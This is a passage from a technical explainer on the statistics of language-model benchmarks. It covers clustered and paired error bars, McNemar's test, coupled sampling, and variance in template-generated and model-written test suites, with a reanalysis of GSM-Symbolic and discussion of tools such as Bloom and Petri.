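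A nested bootstrap also counts some of the variance twice, as Indeed found when it redrew both items and runs. Differences between families already reflect which tasks each family happens to contain, so redrawing the tasks counts that variation again. For a plain pass rate of 70%, with three tasks per family and eight attempts per task, the nested interval is about 9% too wide if the variance is 0.08 between families, 0.08 between tasks in a family and 0.05 between attempts. Redrawing whole families and keeping their tasks and attempts unchanged avoids this. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, redraws whole clusters this way.

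METR's intervals omit other sources of error. For example, the bootstrap treats each task's human completion time as exactly known, although METR had to estimate many of these times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%.

### Too few clusters

The clustered standard error is reliable only when there are many clusters. For each cluster, the formula adds up the items' deviations from the observed score and squares the total. One squared total is a very poor estimate of that cluster's variance, so the formula relies on averaging over many clusters, and adding items to the same few clusters doesn't make it reliable. The estimate also tends to be too small, because the observed score is computed from those same clusters and so tends to be closer to their results than the true score is.

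Cameron and Miller say "few" can mean anything from under 20 to under 50 clusters of equal size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a false positive rate of 5% have a rate of 8% to 12%. In later lecture slides, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), Cameron and Miller warn that intervals can be too narrow even with many clusters. One cause is very unequal cluster sizes, since a few large clusters can then determine most of the result.

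With G clusters, the evaluator can easily make two corrections, multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) and replacing 1.96 with the multiplier from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight clusters, that multiplier is 2.36, and the two corrections together make the interval 29% longer.

A third option is the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which economists developed for this problem. To test whether the true harmful response rate could be 5%, the evaluator computes each item's distance from 5%, then tosses a coin for each cluster to decide whether to reverse the sign of all its distances. The evaluator recomputes the test statistic after each round of tosses and counts how often it is at least as extreme as the original. Flipping whole clusters together preserves the correlation within them. The method often works better than the corrected formula, but not always. With eight clusters,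 there are only 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. With five clusters it is 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

#### A safety test with eight scenario families

Suppose the 400 requests come from eight scenario families with 50 requests each, and model A's harmful response rates in these families are 2%, 4%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 18% and 28%. The overall rate is still 10%. With both corrections, the standard error for new families is 3.1 points and the 95% interval runs from 2.6% to 17.4%. This interval is approximate, because the rates are skewed and eight families are too few for the average to follow a bell curve closely.

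The evaluator can make a much more precise claim about new requests from these same eight families. The standard error is then about 1.4 points, and the interval runs from roughly 7% to 13%. This claim does not extend to other kinds of misuse, but it may be all a developer needs if its policy lists exactly these eight.

Publishing the eight rates separately also helps, because the average hides the family at 28%. Leaving out one family at a time shows how much the score depends on each. Without the worst family the overall rate would be 7.4%, and without the best it would be 11.1%. METR found a stronger dependence when it left out its publicly available tasks. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks.

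The evaluator can also check whether a difference between two models is consistent across families. If model B had a lower rate than model A in all eight families, that would be fairly strong evidence that B is safer, because if the two were equally safe, one of them would have the lower rate in every family only about 2 times in 256.

Eight families are least informative when the model behaves well in all of them. If 31% of all scenario families could provoke misbehaviour, a random eight would miss every one of them about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). A perfect result therefore can't rule out problems in nearly a third of families, even with thousands of requests in each of the eight. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 families. In January 2026, METR also estimated that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks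 in each range of lengths. It warned that a less varied set might not include the type of task the AI fails.

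## How does testing two models on the same items sharpen the comparison?

When two models attempt the same items, comparing their scores item by item removes much of the variance that comes from which items were sampled. The remaining variance is often mostly rerun noise, so extra runs can help much more when comparing two models than when scoring one.

### What pairing removes

Let p_Ai and p_Bi be the chances that models A and B pass item i. For each item, the evaluator averages K runs of each model and takes the difference. The average of these differences is the gap between the two scores, and its variance has an item part and a rerun part:

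variance of the gap = (item part + rerun part / K) / N

item part = item variance of A + item variance of B − 2 × covariance of p_A and p_B

rerun part = rerun variance of A + rerun variance of B

The covariance is positive when the same items tend to be hard for both models. Combining two separately calculated standard errors leaves it out, which is correct only if the models attempted different items. Miller shows that including it lowers the variance of the gap by 2 × covariance / N. The variance from rerun noise doesn't change, because the two models' runs of the same item are independent.

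If the models have equal item variances and no rerun noise, a correlation of 0.5 between their p_i halves the variance of the gap. Miller writes that it falls by a third, but this is a slip, since the covariance he gives implies a half. A negative correlation would make the paired error bar longer than the unpaired one, and the longer bar would be correct.

Suppose each model has an item variance of 0.16 and a rerun variance of 0.05, which is consistent with a score of 70%. If their p_i have a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144. Using the same items then reduces the item part of the variance of the score difference from 0.32 to 0.032, while the rerun part stays at 0.10. The table gives the results for 100 items. Its last column is 1.96 standard errors, the smallest gap that would be significant at the 5% level.

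| Analysis | Runs per item | Item part | Rerun part / K | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| Separate | 5 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Paired | 1 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Paired | 5 | 0.032 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

Increasing the number of runs from one to five shortens the unpaired error bar by only 10%, but it shortens the paired one by 37%. Pairing makes no difference to a claim about only these 100 items, because its error bar already excludes item sampling variance. The standard error for that claim is 3.2 points with one run and 1.4 with five.

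With several runs, the evaluator should compare the models' average scores on each item. Pairing model A's first run with model B's first run is meaningless because the order of the runs is arbitrary.

### Why overlapping error bars are a poor test

In the example above, each model's own standard error with one run is 4.6 points, so its 95% interval extends 9 points either way. The two intervals overlap until the gap reaches 18 points, so a 10-point gap would look inconclusive on a chart, even though the paired analysis gives it a p-value of about 0.006.

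Two models' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap only when their scores differ by more than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), where SE_A and SE_B are the models' standard errors. The correct threshold for models tested on separate sets of items is 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is always smaller. When both models are tested on the same items, a positive correlation between their scores lowers the threshold further.

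The overlap test is reliable only when the intervals don't overlap. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, explains that two 95% intervals that don't overlap imply a p-value below 5%. This holds for paired data too, because the standard error of the difference between two models' scores can't exceed the sum of their standard errors. It doesn't hold if the bars show one standard error, or if they cover only rerun noise and the claim is about the wider population of items.

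A reader who knows the correlation between the two models' item scores can calculate the paired standard error without the item-level data:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

Miller recommends publishing this correlation along with the gap and its paired standard error. The formula uses the correlation between observed scores, which rerun noise makes lower than the correlation between the p_i. In the example, it would be 0.69 with one run per item and 0.85 with five, compared with 0.9 for the p_i. Largely the same items can therefore be hard for both models even when the published correlation is modest.

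### Counting only the disagreements

With one pass/fail run per item, a paired comparison depends almost entirely on the items where the models disagree. In the safety test from the first section, model A complied with 40 of the 400 harmful requests and model B with 28. Suppose the results overlapped like this:

| | B complied | B refused |
|---|---|---|
| **A complied** | 20 | 20 |
| **A refused** | 8 | 352 |

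The models behaved the same way on 372 requests, so those requests don't show that either model is safer. Of the other 28, A alone complied with 20 and B alone with 8. If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of 28 tosses splitting 20 to 8 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.036. This calculation is the exact version of *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947.

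The standard error of the gap is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, where b and c are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement and N is the number of items. Here it is 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 5.6 points for B's advantage. The separate analysis gave an interval of −0.9 to 6.9 points, which includes zero, so the advantage is statistically significant only in the paired analysis.

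The same scores can also lead to the opposite conclusion. If the models had complied with only 3 requests in common, A alone would have complied with 37 and B alone with 25. The p-value would then be about 0.16 and the standard error 2.0 points, no better than in the separate analysis. Published rates of 10% and 7% aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used McNemar's test to check whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make it worse. When they stored some of Llama 3.1 8B's intermediate results in a less precise number format, its accuracy across several benchmarks fell by 0.79 points. That drop was hard to distinguish from noise when they treated the two scores as independent, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. They used a one-sided version, which is appropriate when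 only a decline matters and the evaluator decides this in advance.

Pairing helps so much when comparing a model with its compressed copy because the two rarely disagree. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 when both score near 50% and disagree on 10% of items. They report detecting drops as small as 0.3 points. Small tests remain insensitive to such changes even with pairing, since at the same rate of disagreement a 0.3-point drop would need about 30,000 items to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

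They also recommend removing items on which the two versions are unlikely to disagree. This shrank the MMLU-Pro benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the informative items. Checking whether a model has got worse takes less computation with fewer items, but the smaller test exaggerates the decline because the same number of disagreements is a larger share of the items.

### Paired items in clusters

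The coin-toss reasoning assumes that disagreements are independent, which may fail when items come in clusters. Miller's clustered formula handles this by replacing each score with a difference. Let d_ic be the difference between the models on item i of cluster c, and d̄ the overall gap:

clustered paired standard error = (1/N) × √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

Here i and j run over all items in the same cluster, including i = j. As with a single score, it is easier to compute from the cluster totals.

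The 400 requests could come from the eight scenario families in the previous section, with 50 from each. The rates below match the table of 28 disagreements.

| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 18% | 28% | 10% |
| Model B | 4% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 18% | 7% |
| Difference (points) | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 3 |

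Both models do worst on family 8, so much of the variation between families cancels in the gap between their scores. With both corrections for having few clusters, the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points. It would be 3.7 points if the evaluator combined the two models' separate clustered standard errors. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.7 to 6.7 points. Because this interval includes zero, the test doesn't establish that B would be safer on new families, though B is probably safer on new requests from these eight.

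### What happens across many pairs of models

How much pairing helps in practice depends on how similar the models are. Wang compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of item-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. The main analysis covers pairs with fairly close scores, because the other pairs can be told apart without statistics.

With one run per item, the variance of the paired gap was usually close to s(1 − s)/N, the textbook variance of a single score, where s is either model's score and N is the number of items. The standard error reported for one model's score is therefore also a rough standard error for the gap between it and a similar model on the same items. An unpaired analysis would give a standard error about 1.4 times as large, so pairing reduces the error about as much as doubling the number of items would.

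Wang explains this by assuming that two similar models have the same pass probability p_i on every item, and that the p_i follow a U-shaped beta distribution, in which many items are nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Half of each model's variance, s(1 − s), is then item variance, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The other half is rerun variance, which adds across the two models, so the difference has a variance of s(1 − s), the same as a single model's.

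After the two models' scores were paired by item, rerun noise was usually larger than item noise. On MATH500, the rerun part of the standard error was about twice the item part, so the rerun variance was about four times as large. At that ratio, using five runs per item instead of one would shorten the error bar by 40%.

Wang's estimates for models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 exercises show the combined benefit:

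| Analysis | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, one run | 6 | 12 |
| Separate, many runs averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either method alone lowers the threshold from 12 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. A true gap equal to the threshold would reach significance only about half the time, so a planned test needs a margin, which a power calculation provides.

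The benefit can be even larger for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, testing them on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The separate analysis showed no meaningful difference, while the paired analysis gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. This removed most of the noise because the item part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the rerun part. The averaging also combined five slightly different models, so the result applies to the two training runs rather than to any single version.

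With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant if it is consistent. Wang gives the example of two models, one that passes every item 60% of the time and another 61%. Even when that difference is statistically significant, the evaluator still has to decide whether one percentage point matters.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the results may not carry over to refusals or harmful responses. The analysis also ignores clustering, which could make the true errors larger. Even among correctness tests, multiple-choice benchmarks on which models do little better than chance are an exception. The noise there is closer to that of two independent scores, presumably because models that are guessing don't tend to miss the same questions.

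### Why the LeetCode study found the opposite

Zhou and colleagues found that item variance was much larger than rerun variance. This is compatible with Wang's finding because Zhou's variance components describe single models, while Wang's describe differences between models. The worked example fits both findings. Item variance is about three times rerun variance for each model (0.16 against 0.05), but only about a third of rerun variance for the paired gap (0.032 against 0.10).

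For two models with the same variance components and one run per item, rerun noise is the larger part of the gap whenever

correlation of the p_i > 1 − rerun variance / item variance

The threshold is 0.69 in the worked example and 0.66 for the median model in the LeetCode study. It is about 0.95 for a very consistent model such as Qwen-Turbo.

Even with paired comparisons, Zhou and colleagues could separate only three of the 15 neighbouring pairs. For those three, their published figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the two models' p_i. The probability that one model beats the other implies a standard error for the gap, which implies a correlation of about 0.64 for one pair and 0.79 for the other two. The item part of the gap's variance is then about 0.09 in each pair, and the rerun part with one run is about 0.12, 0.10 and 0.04.

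Rerun noise and item variance were therefore of similar size before averaging. Averaging over five runs cut the rerun parts to 0.024 or less, so item variance dominated even in the paired comparison. Adding problems would have helped much more than adding runs. These three pairs may not be typical, because they had the clearest gaps. The low temperature of 0.3 probably contributed too, as in Wang's CRUXEval results.

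### Sharing the random numbers

Pairing leaves the rerun part alone because each model samples its responses independently. An evaluator with enough access can give both models the same random numbers, so that some of this noise cancels too. The rerun part then becomes

rerun variance of A + rerun variance of B − 2 × covariance of their runs on the same item

One way to sample a token is to draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, add each number to that token's log-probability, and choose the token with the highest total. This method chooses each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. If both models use the same random numbers, they usually choose the same token when their probabilities are similar.

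Suppose model A answers a true/false question correctly 70% of the time and model B 60%. If their answers are sampled independently, the variance of the difference in their scores is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. If both answers are sampled using the same random numbers, B is never right when A is wrong, and they disagree only 10% of the time, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. The expected gap is still 10 percentage points because each model's chance of being right is unchanged.

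Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. It needed 40% fewer samples than independent sampling to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The saving reached 75% for very similar models, but there was none for dissimilar ones. The method probably helps less with long responses, because once the two texts diverge, each model's next token depends on a different context and the shared random numbers no longer lead to the same tokens.

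If sharing removed three quarters of the rerun variance in the worked example, the paired standard error with one run would fall from 3.6 points to 2.4, almost as low as with five independent runs.

The method requires access to each model's next-token probabilities, control over the random numbers and a shared vocabulary. This largely limits it to open models from the same family and to developers comparing versions of their own models. Setting the same seed for two unrelated models is not a substitute, because the same random number may correspond to different tokens in each model. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of economic simulations, found that reusing seeds helps only when the outcomes are positively correlated. Each item also needs its own random numbers, because reusing them across items would create the shared run effects that Ali found.

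Developers can also reuse whole responses across two models. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, compared a model with later versions of itself during training. Their method draws a response from the original model and reuses it for the updated one with probability min(1, q_new/q_old), where q_new and q_old are the probabilities that the updated and original models give to that response. Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the responses that have become more likely. Each version's responses still follow its own distribution.

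When both versions of a model give identical responses, those responses add nothing to the difference between their scores, so the evaluator doesn't need to pay a judge to score them. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the combined cost of generating and judging responses by 46% to 51% at about the same precision. The researchers chose the precision level for this comparison after the runs finished. An evaluator who also wants each version's own score still has to judge the identical responses.

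Coupling is harder with more than two models because not every pair can be matched as closely as possible at once. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (2026) arranges several decision-making policies in a tree and matches each one with its neighbours, without changing how any policy behaves on its own.

### Why one baseline can't serve a whole leaderboard

Paired error bars are difficult to show on a leaderboard. An unpaired analysis gets the variance of the gap between two models' scores by adding the models' individual variances, so one error bar per model is enough. A paired analysis also includes a covariance that is specific to each pair, so a leaderboard of 16 models would need error bars for 120 pairs.

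Some leaderboards have tried to avoid this by comparing every model with one fixed baseline and printing the paired error beside each score. Wang points out that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, and CRUXEval both used this method, and that the resulting error bars are not valid for comparing the other models with each other.

Suppose A is the baseline, and B and C are versions of another model. All three have the variance components from the worked example, with 100 items and five runs. The p_i of B and C have a correlation of 0.95 with each other but only 0.5 with those of A. The standard error is 4.2 points for the gap between A and either B or C, but only 1.9 points for the gap between B and C. A five-point gap between B and C is therefore significant, although it would look insignificant from the error bars of about 8 points on each model's score.

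The baseline can also make the bars too short. If B and C each correlate with A at 0.8, each one's gap with A has a standard error of 2.9 points. Combining those errors as if they were independent gives a standard error of 4.1 points for the gap between B and C. But B and C could resemble A in different ways and correlate with each other at as low as 0.28, in which case the correct standard error is 5.0 points.

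Wang found few such surprises on real benchmarks when each model ran once on each item. A leaderboard can then report the ordinary standard error of each score and tell readers to use it to judge gaps between models with similar scores. This shortcut is less useful after averaging many runs, because the remaining item noise depends more on which two models the reader compares. Publishing the item-level results avoids this problem by letting anyone calculate the paired error for any two models.

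Evaluators can also show how uncertain the ranking is. Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models each time they redrew the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in 57% of these rankings, o4-mini in 35% and DeepSeek-R1 in 11%, with ties for first counted for both models. For all but one model, the 95% interval for rank covered two to four places.

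## What changes when test tasks are generated afresh?

Most of the tests discussed so far have a fixed list of items. Once a list is public, it can end up in the text that developers train models on, and a model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Evaluators can avoid this by generating new tasks for each test. This also gives them an unlimited supply of items and lets them repeat a test with new ones to see how much the score changes. That change can miss most of the item variance, even though it seems to measure it directly.

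Evaluators can generate tasks by writing a *template*, a pattern with blanks for names and numbers, and having a program fill the blanks and calculate the answer. Each filled-in question is an *instance*. Templates suit mathematics and other subjects where a formula gives the right answer. No formula exists for behaviour such as flattery or sabotage, so evaluators describe the behaviour to a language model, which writes scenarios that might provoke it. New numbers protect a test against memorised answers, but a model that has memorised the method for solving a public template could still apply it to any numbers.

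### Three levels of variance

Suppose a test has T templates, m instances of each and K runs of each instance, so the number of items N is T × m. Drawing a template sets the average pass probability of its instances, and the variance of this average across templates is the *template variance*. Filling in the template's blanks sets the pass probability p_i of one instance, which can differ from the template's average because some numbers are harder than others. The variance of p_i within a template, averaged over templates, is the *instance variance*. The model then passes or fails each run, which adds the rerun variance.

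All the results from one template share its difficulty, so only more templates can average that part out. The runs of one instance likewise share the difficulty of its numbers. The variance of the score is therefore

variance of the score = template variance / T + instance variance / (T × m) + rerun variance / (T × m × K)

Regenerating the test changes the instances and the runs but keeps the templates. The spread between generated sets therefore reflects only instance variance and rerun noise, however many sets an evaluator generates, just as the spread between reruns of a fixed test reflects only rerun noise.

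Suppose the template variance is 0.04, the instance variance 0.02 and the rerun variance 0.10, which is consistent with a score of 80%. The table shows the results in percentage points for 100 templates and one run per instance.

| Instances per template | Questions | Spread between generated sets | Standard error for new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
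| 50 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 |

Going from 1 to 50 instances per template makes the score look seven times as stable, but only halves the error bar for new templates. Extra instances can never remove the template variance, so in this example they can cut the variance of the score at most fourfold. Unlimited instances from these 100 templates give the same precision as 400 questions from 400 different templates. Zhou and colleagues calculated a similar variance ceiling for reruns.

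Each template is a cluster, so the standard error computed across the template averages is the right error bar for new templates, and there is no need to estimate the three variances.

### What GSM-Symbolic measured

The best-known test made from templates is *GSM-Symbolic*, a set of school mathematics problems from Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 sets, each with one question from every template. They tested 25 models. Scores varied from set to set, and most models did worse on the generated questions than on the 100 originals. Scores fell much further when each question included an irrelevant remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not perform formal reasoning.

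Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) tested which of these results exceeded chance in their reanalysis, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They argued that the variation between sets was unsurprising, since a model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes will make more of them on some sets than on others. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored between about 69% and 81%. If all the questions were unrelated, the scores of a model this accurate would typically span about 19 points across 50 sets of 100 questions. Ivanova and colleagues think the actual range was only 12 points because the sets share templates.

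The published averages and standard deviations are enough to check this explanation, assuming one run per instance. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that averaged 41.4%, the total variance of a pass/fail result is 0.414 × 0.586 = 0.243. The spread between sets was 3.56 points, so the instance and rerun variances together are 100 × 0.0356² = 0.127. The remaining 0.116 is template variance. The same calculation for four models gives these figures, in percentage points:

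| Model | Spread between sets | Spread if all questions were unrelated | Standard error, new instances | Standard error, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Phi-2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.3 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

Differences between templates account for about half of each model's total variance. The average over 5,000 questions is therefore precise to half a point for these 100 templates, but only to about three points for school problems of this kind.

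### Which drops exceeded chance?

The 100 original questions also form a set with one instance of each template. If the program chose numbers much like the original ones, the originals would in effect be a 51st set, and their score should usually fall within two standard deviations of the generated average. Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasised that the originals were often more than one standard deviation away, but chance alone puts about one set in three that far from the average.

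By the stricter standard, the drops for Gemma 7B (from 50.0% to 25.6%) and Phi-2 (from 53.0% to 41.4%) are clearly too large to be due to chance. Phi-3-small's 5.3-point drop is borderline at two standard deviations, and Mistral's 6.0-point drop is within noise at 1.7 standard deviations.

Ivanova and colleagues had only the published totals, so they compared the two pass rates for each model as if the questions were unrelated. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the generated questions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant change. Because this comparison doesn't pair questions by template, it can miss real drops.

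Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, kept the pairing. They retested 20 of the open models, fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and resampled whole templates 2,000 times to compute the intervals. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

The other 12 may also have been affected. Each template has only one original instance, so the standard error of the drop stays at around 3.5 points for a middling model, no matter how many new instances the program generates. A true drop of 5 points would reach significance only about 30% of the time.

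The drop in most models' scores is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to contain easy numbers, every model would look worse on the generated sets. Many of the models also belong to the same families. When Ivanova and colleagues kept only the largest recent model from each of seven families, the p-value for an overall drop was 0.047, and with the smallest models it was 0.078.

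#### Larger numbers

The generated questions also used larger numbers, which made them harder in a way that has little to do with reasoning. In the template Mirzadeh and colleagues used as an illustration, the original question has a total of 62 toys, but the program picks totals between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimated each of two models' chance of getting all three sums in this template right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the program's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9-point drop the model showed on the whole test, though it comes from a single template.

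Długosz and colleagues found that numbers were larger across the whole generated set, contrary to a statement in the original paper. After they adjusted for number size, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models. When the models wrote Python code and left the arithmetic to the computer, large numbers no longer predicted errors. The drops that lost significance may still be partly real, especially with so few original questions. But the test compared two different populations of questions, which an error bar on either score would not have shown.

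#### Irrelevant remarks

Irrelevant remarks lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.0%, a drop far too large to be chance. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for every model, though more recent work disputes the explanation for it.

Apple did not release those questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) recreated them. Claude Opus 4.6 added a remark to each of 1,000 generated questions, ten from each template, and 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted them, and scores fell about as much as in 2024. But many of the remarks were ambiguous. If a question gives a price and adds that the item cost €12 last month, a reader could reasonably wonder which price to use. GPT-5.5 checked every remark and judged only 117 of the 945 to be irrelevant. On those 117 questions, scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable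 from zero.

A sample of 117 questions is large enough to rule out a 30-point drop, but not a drop of a few points. The filter may have removed difficult questions as well as ambiguous ones, because a remark that one language model classifies as clearly irrelevant is less likely to mislead another. A second check by Opus kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and there was still no detectable drop, although the two checkers agreed only weakly on which remarks were irrelevant.

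The evidence still shows that some small models from 2024 did worse on regenerated questions, partly because the numbers were larger, but it doesn't support the general conclusion that language models cannot reason. The templates are still in use. *LPDS* (2026), which tests whether models cope with harder versions of the same problem, extends the lists of names and objects but keeps the original number ranges. This produces more instances from the same 100 templates, with the same larger numbers.

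#### Different wordings of one question

Rewording a question also creates a new instance of it. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Brittlebench*, 2026) added typos, stray characters, extra context and paraphrases to eight benchmarks. They split each model's variance between questions and versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for up to half of the total.

They ran each version only once, so this share includes rerun noise, and they describe the share as an upper limit on the effect of wording. Running even a sample of the versions twice would separate rerun noise from the effect of wording.

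Recent models are affected too. Typos and spacing changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by about 6.5 points on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks, and those of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by about 9.3. These figures are for the most damaging change of this type on each benchmark, so they overstate the typical effect, because the lowest of several noisy scores is low partly by chance.

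### Scenarios written by a language model

Tests of behaviour now often use a language model to write the items. One open-source tool for this is *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), released through Anthropic. The evaluator describes a behaviour, and a model writes scenarios that might provoke it. Another model plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model being tested, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

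Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and a tendency to encourage users' delusions. For each model and behaviour, they generated three suites of 100 conversations, and their error bars show the standard deviation across the three. Because a new suite can contain new scenarios, these bars reflect the choice of scenarios as well as rerun noise from the tested model, the simulated user and the judge.

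A standard deviation across three suites describes how much scores vary from suite to suite. A 95% interval for the average of the three would extend about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. The standard deviation is also very uncertain with so few suites, and the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

The bars would also be too short if the model that writes the scenarios keeps reusing the same ideas. The three suites would then resemble three GSM-Symbolic sets, with new details in the same templates. A simple check is to compare the spread between suites with the spread expected from unrelated scenarios, which is 4.6 points for a rate of 30% and 100 conversations. A consistently smaller spread across many tests would suggest that the suites share ideas.

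Bloom's diversity setting lets users create templates deliberately. At 0.2, a suite of 50 conversations has ten scenarios, each in five versions. If results for versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 conversations estimate the average score only about as precisely as 17 unrelated ones would.

Petri, another tool from Anthropic, covers many behaviours at once. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 instructions, each describing a situation for an auditor model to set up. Each of two auditors followed every instruction once, giving 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges then scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores. The charts show 95% confidence intervals, but the caption doesn't specify whether the calculation grouped scores by instruction. Grouping could matter a lot, since the 1,086 scores come from only 181 situations. If all six scores for an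 instruction always agreed, treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow by a factor of 2.4.

Anthropic's own audits are larger. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports about 4,100 investigations per model, based on about 2,100 largely handwritten scenario descriptions. Two investigator models each explored the conversation scenarios once. With at most two investigations per scenario, ignoring that they are grouped by scenario could shorten the 95% intervals by a factor of at most 1.4. Using more scenarios therefore makes the score more precise and limits how much this mistake can shorten the intervals.

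### Giving both models the same tasks

An evaluator comparing two models should generate the tasks once and give them to both. This keeps the comparison paired, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel. Suppose both models have the variances from the worked example, and the difficulty of templates and of instances correlates at 0.9 between them. With one run per instance and 100 templates per model, the standard error of the gap, in points, is:

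| What the two models share | 1 instance per template | 50 instances per template |
|---|---|---|
| Templates and instances | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Templates only | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 5.7 | 2.9 |

With many instances per template, it hardly matters whether two models see the same numbers, because each model's average already covers many different ones. Sharing the templates still matters a lot. Model-written scenarios often have only one instance each, so generating them separately for each model loses the pairing altogether. In the main Bloom results, each model had its own suites, so a comparison between two models has to include the scenario variance of both.

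A program that fills templates will produce the same questions again if the evaluator reuses its random seed. A language model may write different questions even with identical settings, because small differences in the server's arithmetic can change its text. Saving the scenarios and reusing them is safer. Gupta and colleagues did this when they gave the same 50 scenarios to four simulators. Bloom can also send every model exactly the same words, but only in tests with a single message and reply.

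In a longer conversation, the simulated user reacts to what the tested model writes. If model A agrees to a request and model B asks why, the simulator will answer B's question and perhaps try a different argument. From then on the two models are responding to different items that share only an opening scenario. The evaluator can still compare the models' average scores on each scenario, but these will correlate less than scores on identical questions, so pairing removes less of the variance. Replaying the user's messages from A's conversation to B would restore the pairing, but the later ones might make no sense after B's replies.

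Adaptive conversations also affect what the score measures. Bloom's simulator stops when it has provoked the behaviour or reached the maximum number of turns, so a model that resists faces more attempts than one that shows the behaviour at once. The result also depends on the simulator's skill. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. On the 10-point scale, this model scored about 6 points above the ordinary model with other simulators, but only about 1 point above it with GPT-5 as the simulator.

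### How far the claim reaches

A generated test supports a claim about the tasks its generator would produce, which may differ from the tasks the evaluator cares about. A template generator's limits are visible in its code, but a language model's are harder to see. Gupta and colleagues measured them by asking four models to write 100 questions each for a test of political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, Grok 4's leaned towards Democratic positions more than any other model's, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more questions with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Thousands more questions from any one of these models would narrow the error bar but not correct the slant.

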